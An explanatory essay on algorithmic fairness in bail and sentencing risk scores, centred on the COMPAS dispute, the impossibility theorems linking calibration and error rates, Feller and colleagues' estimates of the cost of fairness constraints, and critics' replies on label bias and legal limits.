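# Avi Feller on algorithmic fairness as a policy tradeoff, and his critics

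## What did the dispute over COMPAS show about fair risk scores?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether institutions treat people and groups fairly when they use algorithms to predict behaviour or to decide who gets a loan, a job or release from jail. Avi Feller, a statistician at the public policy school of the University of California, Berkeley, has set out his position in three co-written works. With Sam Corbett-Davies, Emma Pierson and Sharad Goel, then at Stanford University, he published *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016) in the Washington Post. The same four and the legal scholar Aziz Huq wrote *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). Feller later co-signed *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2025), on large language models (LLMs), general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of text. All three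 works argue that criteria of fairness conflict, so satisfying one involves sacrifices that policymakers must weigh.

The thesis grew out of a dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their likelihood of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, which renamed itself equivant in 2017, sold it to courts and prisons across the United States, and officials have consulted the scores when making bail, sentencing and parole decisions. The tool's questionnaire has 137 items, none of them about race. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items concern a defendant's needs and are not used to calculate the risk score.

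### The charge and the reply

In May 2016, the investigative news organisation ProPublica alleged in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its reporters obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, had given to over 7,000 arrested people in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk. The tool was about equally accurate overall for both races, but it made different kinds of errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had been labelled lower risk.

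Northpointe reanalysed the same data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It mainly argued that a black and a white defendant with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. A judge could therefore interpret a score without knowing the defendant's race.

Both sides had their sums roughly right. They were dividing by different totals. Take the people whom the tool rated high risk and who did not reoffend, the false positives. Northpointe in effect asked what share they made up of everyone rated high risk. ProPublica asked what share they made up of everyone who did not reoffend, and that share is the false positive rate:

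false positive rate = people rated high risk who do not reoffend ÷ all people who do not reoffend

Northpointe's standard is a form of calibration, which means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. If Y = 1 stands for reoffending, s for the score and g for the group, calibration requires that Pr(Y = 1 | s, g) = Pr(Y = 1 | s). The link between the two standards is the base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, which in the Broward data is rearrest.

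Calibration is a property of scores. To assess decisions, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used three other criteria in their 2017 paper. Under statistical parity, also called demographic parity, a court detains equal shares of each group. Under conditional statistical parity, it detains equal shares of each group among people who are alike in a few factors accepted as legitimate, such as the number of prior convictions. Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates across groups, or Pr(detained | Y = 0, g) = Pr(detained | Y = 0). ProPublica's main complaint was about risk labels, but applied to detention, it is that COMPAS violates predictive equality. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, counted at least six kinds of fairness, some of them incompatible.

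### Why the two standards collide

In October 2016, Feller and his three co-authors reanalysed about 5,000 of the Broward cases for the Washington Post. The scores had predictive value, as 81% of defendants with the highest score reoffended, compared with 22% of those with the lowest. They were also close to calibrated. At a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended, and the rates matched about as closely at the other nine scores. But overall, 39% of white defendants and 52% of black defendants reoffended. The tool rated 33% of white and 58% of black defendants medium or high risk. Among those who did not reoffend, it gave that rating to 22% of white and 42% of black defendants. ProPublica had found the same gap in a larger sample.

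Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that the first two facts, equal reoffending within each risk category and unequal base rates, make the other two unavoidable. In an invented example, a tool rates 100 people in each of two groups. In both groups, 60% of people with a high rating and 20% of people with a low rating reoffend, so a rating indicates the same risk in both. The groups differ only in how many people get a high rating, 60 in group A and 30 in group B.

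| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating, reoffend | 36 | 18 |
| High rating, do not reoffend | 24 | 12 |
| Low rating, reoffend | 8 | 14 |
| Low rating, do not reoffend | 32 | 56 |
| Base rate | 44% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 24/56 = 43% | 12/68 = 18% |

Group A has more high ratings, which puts more people in the numerator of its false positive rate. It also has fewer people who stay out of trouble, which shrinks the denominator. Its false positive rate is therefore higher, even though nobody has overestimated the risk of anyone in the group.

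Suppose officials now want to lower group A's false positive rate to match group B's. Without knowing who will reoffend, they would have to move about 35 of the 60 people with high ratings into the low category. That leaves 10 false positives out of 56, or 18%, as intended. But the 35 people moved still have a 60% chance of reoffending. A low rating now goes with a 39% chance of reoffending in group A and a 20% chance in group B, so a judge needs to know the defendant's group to interpret "low risk".

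Two papers turned this arithmetic into theorems. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores on any scale and imposed three conditions. The first is a strict form of calibration, under which three in ten of the people in each group who score 0.3 have the outcome. The second requires both groups to have the same average score among people who do not have the outcome, and the third requires the same among people who do. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even a score that nearly meets all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a human judge as much as to a computer program. They declined to recommend one condition over another.

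Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked with a simple division into high and low risk. Her counterpart to calibration is predictive parity, which means that people rated high risk reoffend equally often in each group. (The two can come apart: a calibrated ten-point score may fail predictive parity at a given cutoff, because members of one group may cluster just above the cutoff while members of the other lie far above it.) She showed that the error rates obey an identity:

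FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. For group A in the example, the formula correctly gives 0.44/0.56 × 0.4/0.6 × 36/44 = 43%. Some critics had said that ProPublica set its cutoff too low and that only scores above seven should count as high risk, but Chouldechova found a marked imbalance remained at that cutoff too.

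The theorems rule out equal error rates, but they do not prove that the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate, as is sometimes claimed. That claim is correct when there are two risk categories and both groups reoffend at the same rate within each, as in the Washington Post article. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, extends it to any calibrated predictor, but it does not hold for all of them. For example, if everyone in one group has a 40% risk, while in another group a tenth of the people have an 80% risk and the rest 20%, a cutoff at 50% flags nobody in the first group. The first group's false positive rate is then zero, lower than the second group's, although its base rate is higher (40% against 26%). The direction and size of the gap depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on the average.

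### Is calibration a matter of fairness?

An impossibility theorem doesn't determine which criterion to give up, but Feller and his co-authors wrote that "it's hard to call a rule equitable" if it fails Northpointe's standard. They imagined officials responding to ProPublica by giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky black defendants, and argued that this would violate a basic tenet of equal treatment.

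They did not conclude that COMPAS was fair. Northpointe kept its formula secret, which made a full check impossible, and they warned that arrests may be a biased record of crime. They also took ProPublica's figures seriously. Because the errors fall more heavily on black defendants, they saw an obligation to look for other policies, such as an end to money bail. They thought a fair score must be calibrated, but that calibration alone does not make using the score fair.

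Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the two standards concern different questions and so are not rival conceptions of fairness. Calibration is relevant to what we should believe about a person with a given score, but fairness usually concerns how to treat that person, which belief alone doesn't determine. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial and find him liable in a civil one. A doctor who thinks it very unlikely that a baby has caught rabies from a bat treats her anyway, because an untreated case is fatal. In both examples, the decision depends on how bad each kind of error would be, which a calibrated score doesn't measure.

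The distinction is sound, and it shows that a correctly estimated 60% chance of rearrest does not by itself justify jail. But Feller and his co-authors had not inferred that it does. Their thought experiment is about how a court acts on risk scores. If the court applies one cutoff to everyone and the scores overstate the risk of white defendants, it will jail some white defendants while releasing black defendants who are just as dangerous.

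Hellman's own reasoning implies that this outcome is wrong. She imagines a jury that needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict a white defendant but only a balance of probabilities to convict a black one, and calls this disparate treatment. A court that applies one cutoff to a miscalibrated score does much the same thing, though perhaps unknowingly. Hellman comes close to granting this. Discussing an exam that measures men's knowledge less reliably than women's, she concedes that unequal accuracy can be unfair, depending on whether the errors raise or lower people's marks. Errors that inflate one group's risk scores plainly harm that group when those scores lead to jail.

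What remains of her objection is that miscalibration leads to unequal treatment only where officials take scores at face value. A judge who knew that a score of seven meant a 50% risk for one group and a 70% risk for another could correct for the difference, but only by considering the defendant's race, which American law generally disfavours. In that setting, it is hard to separate what a judge believes about a score from how the judge treats the defendant, and the 2016 article's argument is stronger.

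Other philosophers have also criticized calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and sees no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard. But employers seldom record numerical predictions that anyone could check, so people may not complain because they lack evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* attributes another objection to Lily Hu: everyone belongs to many groups, and an imperfect score that is calibrated between black and white defendants will not be calibrated across all the others. This limits what Northpointe could claim, since a score of seven may correspond to the same risk for both races but to different risks for the young and the old, though it does not make a failure of calibration by race more acceptable.

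On error rates, Hellman and the 2016 authors are closer than her criticism suggests. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, since it seems to show how much weight a system gives to each kind of mistake. If the ratio differs by race, the system appears to put more weight on avoiding wrongful release for one group and wrongful detention for the other. But she accepts that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio also changes with the base rate. She treats an unequal ratio as a reason for suspicion, which obliges officials to check their data and ask whether the difference in base rates resulted from past injustice.

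Long gives error rates no such role and argues that equal false positive rates tell us nothing about fairness. He imagines that a high COMPAS score brought a cash payment. To equalise false positive rates, officials would then have to require a higher score from black defendants than from white ones before paying them. The case shows that unequal false positive rates cannot be wrong in themselves, regardless of what the label leads to. They may still matter when it leads to jail, and there Hellman's more cautious view seems right. Long's other point is harder to answer. If one cutoff on a calibrated score yields unequal false positive rates, a court can equalise them only by treating some equally risky people differently according to their group, and the 2017 paper estimates how much that would reduce public safety.

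## What does it cost to satisfy a fairness criterion?

To estimate what a fairness criterion costs, Corbett-Davies and colleagues first had to put a value on a bail policy. They weighed the violent crime that detention prevents against the social and economic costs of jailing people. In their notation, X is everything the court can observe about a defendant, such as age and criminal record. The decision rule d(X) gives the probability that the court detains a person with those features, and the risk p is the probability that such a person would commit a violent crime if released. The constant c, between 0 and 1, is the cost of one detention in units of violent crime prevented. If c is 0.25, four detentions are worthwhile only if they prevent at least one violent crime. With E standing for the average over all defendants,

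value of a rule = E[d(X)(p − c)]

They called this "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term effects. The measure also treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally costly, though dropping those assumptions barely changes the results.

### Why the criteria require different cutoffs

Detaining a defendant with risk p adds p − c to the total, which is a gain only if p is greater than c. Without a fairness constraint, the best policy is therefore to detain everyone whose risk is at least c, regardless of race.

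Suppose the court must satisfy statistical parity by detaining 30% of each group. It prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest 30% of each, so if one group has a larger share of high-risk members, its risk cutoff is higher. The court might detain black defendants whose risk is at least 20% and white defendants whose risk is at least 10%. Under conditional statistical parity, the same happens within each category of legitimate factors, such as the number of prior convictions, so the cutoffs vary with those factors as well as with race.

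The proof for predictive equality works by swapping people. If a rule equalises false positive rates but does not use a cutoff within each group, then in at least one group it must detain some people while releasing others who are riskier. Suppose the court releases 100 of those detainees, each with a 10% risk. On average, 90 of them would not have offended. The court can then detain 150 people with a 40% risk without changing the group's false positive rate, because on average 90 of them would not have offended either. The swap detains 50 more people and prevents 50 more violent crimes (60 instead of 10). This is an improvement because each prevented crime counts as a gain of 1 and each detention as a loss of less than 1. A swap like this can improve any rule that lacks a cutoff within each group, so the best rule must have one in every group.

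The group cutoffs could coincide, but only if the groups' risks happen to be distributed in a way that allows it. Otherwise, if the number of detainees stays fixed, satisfying the criterion increases expected violent crime. For example, detaining someone with a 15% risk in place of someone with a 35% risk adds 0.2 expected violent crimes. The total increase depends on how many such exchanges the criterion requires and how far apart the risks are.

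### The estimate from Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured that total with ProPublica's data. They kept 3,377 black and white defendants whose records showed whether police had arrested them for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own risk model on every available feature except race and used it instead of the COMPAS scores, which predicted slightly less well. For each criterion, they looked for the cutoffs that prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, setting the cutoffs on 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the rest.

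| Criterion | Detainees who would go free under a single cutoff | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

These figures are averages over the splits, and the rises are relative to a single cutoff. If released defendants would commit 100 violent crimes under a single cutoff, they would commit about 109 under statistical parity. The court would detain 300 of every 1,000 defendants under either policy, but about 51 of the 300 would be different people.

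The estimate for conditional statistical parity depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate. Feller and his coauthors accepted only the number of prior convictions, grouped into four bands. If they had accepted every feature in the data, the criterion would have imposed no constraint and the estimate would have been zero.

A single cutoff has drawbacks too. In the same data, it detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates were 32% and 14%.

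### Do unequal error rates reveal unequal treatment?

The authors traced these gaps to infra-marginality, a term from economic research on discrimination. A cutoff determines how the court treats the marginal defendant, whose risk is right at the cutoff, but a false positive rate also depends on defendants further from it. In a simulation, they gave two groups the same average risk but put more high-risk people in one. Under a single cutoff, that group had higher detention and false positive rates. Equal base rates, which remove the conflict in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, therefore do not guarantee equal error rates under a single cutoff.

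Economists who study police searches or lending usually can't see the cutoff a person applied, so they have to infer it from outcomes. Anyone with access to an algorithm can read its cutoff directly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought it odd to judge such a system by error rates, which are a poor guide to the cutoff. Their argument is convincing if the question is whether the court holds everyone to one standard. It doesn't address the objection that the burden itself falls on twice as large a share of harmless black defendants as of harmless white ones.

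Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most with some technical background, to judge such gaps in a hypothetical system for detecting cancer in two racial groups. The survey varied what participants were told about the accuracy of models trained on each group alone. Participants rated the fairness of three systems: one that matched the higher accuracy for both groups, one that gave both the average, and one that kept the difference. They preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap.

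This gives the 2017 argument only modest support. The study varied accuracy rather than base rates, and it concerned cancer tests rather than jail sentences. The preference for keeping the gap over raising both groups to the higher level was also statistically weak. It is a strange preference, since raising both to that level would have helped one group without hurting the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as an anchor. Participants also seemed to care about the cause of the gap, since they no longer clearly favoured keeping it when the group with better results also had more training data.

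### The constitutional argument

Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that policymakers face a difficult choice and that the best course is unclear, but they gave a reason to prefer a single cutoff for all defendants. Under race-specific cutoffs, a court may release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. American judges would probably apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding equal protection test under the Constitution, which requires a policy to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A single cutoff avoids that problem and also prevents the most crime, which in their view strengthens the case for it.

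This was a reasonable prediction about American courts, since a race-specific cutoff is an explicit racial classification. But it shows only that a policy is legally risky, not that it is unfair. Someone who thinks unequal false positive rates are unjust could conclude that the constitutional doctrine is wrong. The legal argument is also narrower than the theorem, which applies equally to men and women, for whom American courts use a less demanding test, and to countries with other constitutions. Strict scrutiny does not always defeat a policy, either. *Fisher v. University of Texas* (2016), which the paper cited for the standard, upheld a race-conscious admissions programme.

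They made an exception for university admissions. They noted that a university often wants the best class, which may not consist of the best individual applicants, so it may depart from a single cutoff to bring together students with varied backgrounds. In June 2023, the Supreme Court removed most of the legal basis for doing this by race. It ruled 6–3 that admissions programmes aimed at the educational benefits of diversity are unconstitutional, as the law firm Troutman explained in *Supreme Court Reverses Affirmative Action* (2023). According to the headnotes to *Students for Fair Admissions Inc v President and Fellows of Harvard College*, the universities' goals were too vague to measure, and their programmes used race as a stereotype or a negative and had no logical end point.

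The Court did not expressly overrule its earlier admissions cases, but *The Goose and the Gander*, a comment in the Texas Law Review, reports wide agreement that it did so in effect. *Admissions and Access to Higher Education After SFFA v. Harvard* points out that universities may still consider an applicant's own experiences, including experiences of race. The authors' observation that a university chooses a group still holds, but a university can no longer lawfully act on it by setting a separate cutoff for each race.

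The ruling also makes race-specific cutoffs for bail harder to defend than they were in 2017. A court could measure a gap in false positive rates, so the goal of closing it would not be too vague. But if the number of detainees is fixed, lowering the cutoff for white defendants jails some who would have gone free had they been black, which looks very much like using race as a negative.

### Is the cost usually this large?

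Other researchers have found much smaller trade-offs. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four programmes with too few resources for everyone in need. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San José, California, had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect for safety violations, and El Salvador's education ministry had to find 10,000 students likely to drop out. The fourth case, based on public data, concerned 1,000 school fundraising projects at risk of failure.

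Their fairness criterion was equal recall, meaning that a programme reaches the same share of the people in need in each group. Under the original models, recall in Kansas was at least 40% higher for white than for black people, and the largest gap in El Salvador was 250%. The researchers then set a separate cutoff for each group, as in the 2017 theorem, and tested these cutoffs on later data. The gaps shrank substantially, while precision, the share of selected people who were in need, changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings.

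Part of the contrast with Broward County comes from the units. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reported crime by released defendants as a percentage rise from a small base. If a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 60 of the 700 it releases would commit a violent crime, a 9% rise means about five more violent offenders among those released. The paper's detention and error rates imply a figure of about 60 if one defendant in six would reoffend violently. Precision among the detainees falls by just under two percentage points, or by about one and a half under predictive equality. The Broward losses are still larger than those in the four programmes, but comparing "9%" with "negligible" exaggerates the difference.

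The rest probably comes from differences between the tasks. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that equalising recall sacrifices little accuracy when a programme selects only the top of a list, because people in need are common there and a small shift in a group's cutoff brings in many of them. El Salvador's programme would have reached about 3% of students, whereas the Broward exercise detained 30% of defendants. The researchers expected larger losses in programmes that reach further down the list, and where a model is much less accurate for one group, but they did not test either idea directly. The stakes also differ, since a mistaken offer of help wastes money and a mistaken detention puts a harmless person in jail.

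Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, questioned the demand for exact equality. In practice, they argued, officials may accept a difference of a few points between groups. They first considered a tool that must have similar false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy for two groups. If γ is the permitted difference on each measure and ε is the difference in base rates, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is

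4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, the formula gives 75%. But overall accuracy was not the problem with COMPAS. Bell and colleagues had no formula for the harder combination in Chouldechova's theorem, where a high rating must be equally reliable for each group, so they used a computer search. It still found many solutions when base rates differed by 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by 20.

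They then examined five real datasets on exams, loans, diabetes and American households. For 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, they checked whether any selection of people would satisfy all three conditions without lowering precision. Such a selection existed for 29 of them. One of the three exceptions involved a German exam on which 27% of rural and 9% of urban students had the outcome.

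The experiment is seriously limited, however, because the software made its selections using the true outcomes, which no judge or lender knows when deciding. It showed that fair lists exist, but Bell and colleagues acknowledged that finding a model that produces them remains an open problem. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the cost estimates from Broward County, where the cutoffs had to rely on predicted risk.

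*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, which Feller co-signed in 2025, makes the stronger claim that no system can satisfy such criteria together, even approximately. But the arithmetic permits an approximation even in the case that started the dispute, where the Washington Post analysis found reoffending rates of 39% for white defendants and 52% for black defendants. At those rates, a hypothetical tool's high ratings could prove correct for 60% of white and 65% of black defendants who receive them, while the tool gives high ratings to 45% of white and 40% of black reoffenders. By Chouldechova's formula, its false positive rates would be 19% and 23%, so the two groups would differ by no more than 5 points on all three measures.

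Such a tool would be a poor one, though, because it would miss 60% of black reoffenders, compared with the 28% that COMPAS missed in ProPublica's count. Raising the cutoff for black defendants might not produce such a tool anyway, because those still above the cutoff would be riskier on average, and the gap in reliability could reopen. In Broward County, a single cutoff left false positive rates 18 points apart, too far for a small tolerance to allow. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that cutoffs remain the best policy when false positive rates need only be close, so a court with a 5-point tolerance would still have to set different cutoffs by race, though it would give up less than if the rates had to be equal.

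In a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (2025), Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, rejects the idea of a general tradeoff on conceptual rather than experimental grounds. He argues that a tradeoff can arise only if the fairness criterion does not itself incorporate accuracy, the recorded outcome closely tracks what officials care about, and that outcome is unbiased.

The condition about the criterion is mistaken because error rates can be equal across groups and still be high. A court that detained 30% of defendants by lottery would have a false positive rate of 30% for every group without predicting anything. Cofone reasons that measures such as equal error rates already require accuracy, so improving fairness by those measures cannot reduce accuracy. But predictive equality is one of these measures, and satisfying it in Broward County involved a tradeoff.

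Cofone is more convincing when he cites research on model multiplicity, which finds that developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but affect groups differently. They may then be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy by choosing another model. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows how this can coexist with the impossibility theorems. It proves that, for a model that is calibrated overall, miscalibration within groups and imbalance in errors between groups, suitably weighted, add up to the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how much the groups differ in their outcomes. At a given level of error, reducing one kind of unfairness therefore increases the other, but a more accurate model lowers the total. The 2017 estimates describe the choice a court faces once it has a risk model, and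 the 2017 paper also recommended better data as a way to lower error rates.

Cofone's strongest argument is that fairness constraints need not make predictions of recidivism less accurate, because they can correct for racial bias in rearrest records. He and Warut Khern-am-nuai reached this conclusion by analysing the COMPAS data in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2025). The Broward estimates of 9%, 7% and 4% are all based on arrests for violent crime. If police are more likely to arrest black than white people for the same conduct, some of the estimated increase may not be additional crime.

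## What happens to the argument when the outcome data are biased?

Researchers call this distortion label bias. Officials care about one outcome, such as crime, but record another, such as arrests, and the gap between the two differs by group. Suppose Adam and Ben each have a 30% chance of committing a violent crime. In Adam's group 80% of offences lead to arrest, and in Ben's group 50% do. A model trained on arrests will estimate Adam's risk at 24% and Ben's at 15%. If the court detains everyone at or above 20%, it will detain Adam and release Ben, though they are equally dangerous. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because police do arrest 24% of people with Adam's score and 15% of people with Ben's.

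This court has two cutoffs when risk is measured by actual offending. People in Adam's group reach the 20% mark when their true risk is 25%, while people in Ben's group reach it only at 40%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues favoured a single cutoff partly because it holds everyone to the same standard, but it doesn't do that here.

The 2017 method would also mismeasure the effect of fairness criteria on public safety. If a criterion made the court release Adam and detain Ben, the expected number of arrests would rise by 0.09, and the method would count that as a loss of public safety even though the expected number of crimes would stay the same.

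### Are arrests for violent crime a reliable record?

In 2017, Feller and his co-authors called arrests "an imperfect proxy" and accepted that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods might lead a model to underestimate the risk of white defendants. But they argued that serious crime, the outcome in their cost estimates, is less open to this bias. That argument doesn't cover their evidence that COMPAS was calibrated, because those figures counted rearrest for any crime. Drug arrests are a particular worry. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, cited evidence that police are substantially more likely to arrest black and Hispanic people than white people for the same drug offences.

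For violent crime, the 2017 paper relied on *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016), a study of a risk tool for federal offenders. Skeem and Lowenkamp argued that police have less discretion over violent crime than over offences such as drug use. They also cited surveys in which about 60% of robbery victims described their attackers as black, which is in line with arrest records, and research in which people's own reports of serious offending showed similar racial differences. They summarized this work by others to justify their choice of outcome and didn't test it themselves.

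In a later study, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a white offender and 42% of cases with a black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% for white offenders, 44% for black offenders) and robbery (36% and 19%), and small for murder and rape.

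Geography explained much of it. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to arrest and 89% of the offenders were black. In Nashville, the figures were 54% and 57%. Within each city, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis alone accounted for half of Tennessee's cases with black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggested that police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. They couldn't tell from their data which explanation was right.

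These findings support part of the 2017 reply. In the Broward data, police rearrested 21% of black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. If both groups had offended at the same rate, police would have to have been about 1.75 times as likely to catch a black offender as a white one. The 16 states show a gap in the opposite direction. If Broward County resembled them, arrests would understate the risk of black defendants, and equal detention rates would probably reduce public safety by more than the 2017 estimate.

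But Florida was not among the 16 states, and the records include only crimes that police knew about. Victims reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Fogliato and colleagues also point out that arrests can match offending in overall racial make-up and still be a poor guide to individuals. A model trained on data from both Tennessee cities would tend to underestimate the danger from people in Memphis. It would also underestimate the danger from people prone to rape, since police make an arrest in only about a quarter of recorded rapes. So biased arrests probably did not create the whole racial gap in violent crime, but the percentages in the 2017 table are less certain than they look.

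### Can a fairness constraint correct the data?

Some researchers argue that a fairness constraint can make decisions more accurate when the records are biased. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that it can under certain conditions. In their model, the records are accurate for a large group A but list some qualified members of a smaller group B as unqualified. They favoured equal opportunity, which Rodolfa and colleagues call equal recall. Here, it requires a rule to accept the same share of qualified people from each group.

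Suppose half of each group look promising on paper, and 80% of the promising applicants and 20% of the others are qualified. The best rule accepts everyone who looks promising. Now suppose biased managers record half of group B's qualified members, chosen at random, as unqualified. For every 100 promising applicants in group B, the records now show 40 qualified and 60 unqualified, so an algorithm that minimises recorded errors will reject them all.

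Equal opportunity prevents this, because the algorithm would also have to reject every qualified applicant in group A, producing far more errors. The constraint still allows the best rule, which accepts 80% of the qualified applicants in group A. Because the managers' mistakes were random, the people in group B still recorded as qualified are typical of all the qualified people in that group, so the best rule accepts 80% of them too. Blum and Stangl showed that if group B is no more than a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the constraint recovers that rule at any mislabelling rate below 100%.

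Other constraints do worse. In the same example, requiring equal false positive rates would forbid the best rule, because that rule accepts 20% of the people recorded as unqualified in group A and 40% in group B. Blum and Stangl also rejected statistical parity, though their worked example concerns qualified people missing from the records altogether.

In bail decisions, an offender whom police never catch is the equivalent of a mislabelled applicant. Requiring the court to detain the same share of future arrestees in each group could correct for this. That requirement isn't one of the three criteria whose tradeoffs Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated, and equal false positive rates would not correct for the missed offenders.

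Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested statistical parity by simulation. They took the COMPAS data, treated the recorded outcomes as the truth and added racial bias to the labels. They also dropped some cases from the test data so that both groups had the same true rate of reoffending. The fairer models often looked less accurate when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when scored against the true labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias.

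Critics listed "Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" (2017) among works that overlook label bias. That is unfair because the paper discusses the problem, although it calculated the costs of fairness from arrest data without adjusting for that bias.

Both results depend on the groups truly being alike. Blum and Stangl assumed equal base rates, equally accurate rules for each group and random errors. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma (2023) extended their proof to other kinds of data and models, but still had to assume that the most accurate rule was already fair. When Wick and colleagues kept the real difference in reoffending between the groups, parity reduced accuracy at first and improved it only once they had added enough label bias.

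Corbett-Davies and Goel described label bias as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but denied that parity constraints can generally overcome it. A parity constraint pushes the groups towards equality whatever the size or direction of the error in the data. Suppose the true average risks in two groups are 30% and 20%, but biased policing produces measured risks of 24% and 10%. Requiring equal detention rates would cancel the effect of the real 10-point difference as well as the 4-point exaggeration. If police catch a smaller share of offenders in the group that already has more recorded arrests, the constraint moves decisions further from the truth.

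Their reply is compatible with the theorem, because a constraint can correct for bias in the records only when the true pattern satisfies it, and officials need outside evidence to know whether it does. The evidence on violent crime doesn't show that it does. The objection is much stronger for drug offences, since Blum and Stangl point to research in which groups commit certain crimes at similar rates but police arrest them at very different rates. If a court detains people based on their risk of rearrest for any offence, part of the apparent cost of fairness could be a product of biased arrest data.

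### Does more information help?

A calibrated score can hide discrimination even when the outcome data are accurate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagined an official who detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30% but wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend. For black defendants, the official uses criminal records to sort people into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, he ignores the records and gives everyone the group average of 20%, which keeps them all below the threshold.

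All these scores are calibrated, since 20% of the people with a score of 20% reoffend in either group. Yet the official detains the high-risk black defendants and releases all the white defendants, including those who are just as dangerous. The paper showed that anyone can produce the same effect by adding random noise to one group's data before fitting the model. An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes can't tell whether the information was already poor or someone degraded it.

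The authors compared this trick to redlining, the practice of refusing loans across whole neighbourhoods. A bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood alone ignores information that would help the group it disfavours, so it can turn away creditworthy minority applicants while its estimates of default remain calibrated. The bail official instead ignores information that would count against the group he favours. The authors found no evidence that makers of risk tools do this on purpose, but warned that carelessness could have similar effects. Their own model slightly outperformed COMPAS, which suggests that the commercial scores omitted some useful information.

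This is one reason the 2017 paper advised officials to inspect the algorithm itself, and it fits the paper's advice to collect more data. Goel later qualified that advice. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed that when a model is trained on a biased label, adding a predictor can improve its forecasts of the label but worsen its forecasts of the true outcome.

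Suppose Adam and Ben each have four prior arrests. Police catch Adam's group 80% of the time and Ben's 50% of the time, so Adam has probably committed about five offences and Ben about eight. If past offending predicts future offending, Ben is more likely to offend again. But Adam may still be more likely to be arrested again, because his area is more heavily policed. A model that uses where people live to predict arrests will raise Adam's score, which improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

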